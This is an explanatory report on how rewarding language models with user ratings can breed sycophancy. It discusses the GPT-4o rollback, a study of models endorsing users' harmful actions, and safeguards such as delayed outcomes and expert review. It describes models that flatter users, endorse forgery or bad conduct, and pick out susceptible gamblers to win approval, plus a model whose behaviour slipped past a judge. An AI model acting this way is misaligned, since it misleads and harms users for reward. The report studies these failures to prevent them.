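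An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal but two points higher on ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and ratings have 20%, the flattering reply's overall advantage is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4,

so training favours honesty. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the advantage is +0.2, and training favours flattery. The change comes when ratings have a third of the weight, and a team that adds several small rewards might pass that point without noticing. OpenAI has not said what weights it used.

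Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared questions, had raised no concerns, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The A/B tests relied on ratings, users' preferences and usage, so they were likely to favour a model that had become better at pleasing people. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

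By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it does not show that ratings caused the problem. To separate the effects of three changes, OpenAI would have to compare eight versions, one for each possible combination. Neither account reports such a comparison. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. The evidence suggests that the new reward contributed to the problem, but not that it was the only cause.

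OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to try some versions with volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates. These changes address the mistake of overruling testers because users were pleased, but they do not remove the incentive to please users. The two accounts were published too soon to show whether the changes worked.

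### Sycophancy and why users prefer it

The problem is not limited to one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of messages:

- The first set had 3,027 requests for personal advice. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48% higher. The paper's wording leaves unclear whether this is a relative increase, which would put the models at 58%, or a difference in percentage points, which would put them at 87%.
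- The second set had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the author's side in 51% of cases.
- The third set had 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature. The models endorsed 47%.

The percentages leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful acts. It openly endorsed 47% of those, which is still a lot of bad advice but only roughly one in ten of all the harmful acts.

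The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or disagreed with them. After eight exchanges, people whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies about half a point higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects did not depend on age, personality or familiarity with AI.

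This preference makes sycophancy different from the targeted harm in the gambling example. If most users prefer a reply that takes their side, a model can earn higher ratings by flattering everyone, without identifying a susceptible minority. General flattery is easier to detect, which may be why many people noticed the GPT-4o update within days. Encouragement that only a few gamblers receive could go unnoticed for much longer.

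Cheng and colleagues studied Americans who speak fluent English, so the preference may be weaker or stronger elsewhere. They compared agreement with disagreement instead of neutral replies because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not what happened to their relationships. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, are older than those in wide use now, so current rates of sycophancy may differ. They suggest that training for user satisfaction has already contributed to sycophancy, which is plausible, but they did not examine how the models became sycophantic.

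### The case for learning from users

Users find faults that developers might not think to look for. For example, Meta's character model often replied in English to people writing in Hindi. The team built new training examples from failures in live conversations and cut the error rate on a set of difficult cases from 75% to 1.5%. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use of the service.

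Learning from users can also help a model adapt to individuals. One farmer may want a single spoken instruction, while another wants the reasons and a table of doses. A model trained on the average of their ratings would suit neither. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each person wants, but acknowledges that a model could use its knowledge of someone's emotional weaknesses to manipulate them. The same information that helps a chatbot tailor its replies to a user would also let it pick out the 20 gamblers.

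Users also have local knowledge that the experts who approve answers may lack. A farmer who gives a thumbs-down to correct advice about fertiliser may know that no shop within a day's walk sells it.

These are strong reasons to learn from use, but weaker reasons to use ratings as the reward. Meta's staff found the Hindi fault in conversations and chose examples to correct it. They also had to collect extra comparisons because their reward model scored English replies higher, even when the message was in Hindi. Training only for a higher score could have made the fault worse. The farmer's thumbs-down is most useful if someone asks what was wrong. Otherwise, the model might learn to recommend whatever farmers already like to buy.

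### Testing the safeguards

A delayed outcome, such as whether the user gambled less a month later, is closer to what matters than an immediate rating. But people who come to harm may be the hardest to reach. Suppose a thumbs-up adds one point to the reward, a report of harm subtracts three, and no report leaves it unchanged. If the team reaches a share f of the people harmed by encouragement, the average reward for encouraging a susceptible user is

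1 − 3f.

Training still rewards encouragement if the team reaches fewer than a third of them. The delay before feedback also has to be long enough. In the simulated advice on risky actions, users enjoyed the activity at first, so waiting a few minutes made the incentive worse. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to emphasise, has a similar weakness, since someone can remain satisfied with a chatbot that supports an addiction. Cheng and colleagues recommend aiming for long-term social outcomes but do not test a way to do it.

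Separate results for vulnerable groups are useful only if they measure harm. In the gambling example, the approval rate among the 20 susceptible users rises from zero to 100% when the chatbot starts encouraging them. On a dashboard of ratings by group, this would look like an improvement. The team should compare how often clinicians judge the replies to each group to be harmful. Even then, the team may have chosen the wrong groups. A breakdown by age, sex and language would not have exposed a model that treated people differently according to their favourite colour.

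Expert review works better if the team deliberately selects highly rated replies. It could send the same messages to the old and new versions and have experts read the pairs where the predicted rating rose most. In the gambling example, these would be the 20 harmful replies, whereas a random sample of 50 would probably contain only one. The team could also send the same message with two backgrounds, one for an independent person and one for someone who relies heavily on the chatbot. If only the second person gets encouragement, the model is targeting people who depend on it. This test can find only the differences the team thinks to try. In a service that takes actions such as booking appointments, reviewers also need the system's records, because the text alone would not show that a booking had failed.

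Experts need the authority to stop a release, which OpenAI's testers lacked. Experts also need to read some low-rated replies, because training on user ratings can remove good behaviour that users dislike, such as refusing to name a drug.

A measure of harm is most trustworthy if it is not used in training. When Williams and colleagues used a judge to filter the training data, the booking model's behaviour changed in a way that the judge did not catch. Keeping the measure separate avoids this, but a team can still make it unreliable by testing too many versions of the model. As with repeated drift tests, a chance error becomes more likely with each test. If 20 harmful versions each have a 10% chance of passing by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. The team should therefore keep a second set of cases for the final decision only. The measure should also include what people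 do after reading a reply. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, reports experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India that record both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions change.

No published test shows that these four safeguards together would make ratings a safe reward for a service used by people in distress. Such a service can get most of the benefit by using ratings to choose conversations for experts to read and, if training is necessary, training on the experts' corrections. A service that buys its model from a supplier should ask whether users' ratings were part of the reward, and repeat the test with two backgrounds whenever the supplier releases a new version.
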